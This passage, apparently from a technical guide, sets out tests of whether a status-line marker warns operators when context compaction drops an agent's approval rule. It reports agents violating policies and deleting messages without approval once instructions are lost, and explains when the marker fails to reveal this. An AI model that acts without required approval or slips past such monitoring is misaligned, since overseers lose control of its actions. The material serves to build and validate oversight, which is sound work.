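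Logging shows whether lapses and violations occur together, but not why. To find out, the operator can delete instructions from copies of saved sessions, substitute dummy tools, and let the agent continue. When Chen deleted a policy from a summary this way, GLM-5.1 violated the policy in 60% of sessions, but in none when it was restored to the same summary.

Four versions of each saved session are enough:

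- With nothing deleted, the status line should appear and the agent should wait for approval. Any lapse here is a false alarm.
- With only the request for the line deleted, the line should stop. If it continues, the agent is copying its old replies, and the marker can't reveal that its instruction has gone.
- With only the approval rule deleted, the line will probably continue while the agent starts deleting messages. This shows how much damage an intact marker can accompany.
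- With the whole opening message deleted, the line should stop before the first attempted deletion. The number of tool calls between the two is the warning time.

If the line stops in all of 30 independent trials without its instruction, the operator can be 95% confident that it would stop at least 90% of the time.

These deletions are artificial, so the operator also needs to know what the harness's own compaction removes. The operator can test this without running the agent, by compacting 100 saved sessions and counting how many summaries keep the request for the line, the approval rule, both or neither. If the rule is missing just as often from summaries that keep the request as from those that lose it, the operator can't use the marker to tell whether compaction has deleted the rule.

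The operator should repeat these tests after changing the model, the harness or the type of work. Wang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4-mini showed that what a summary keeps can depend heavily on the kind of session, so a marker that worked well on one job could easily fail on the next.
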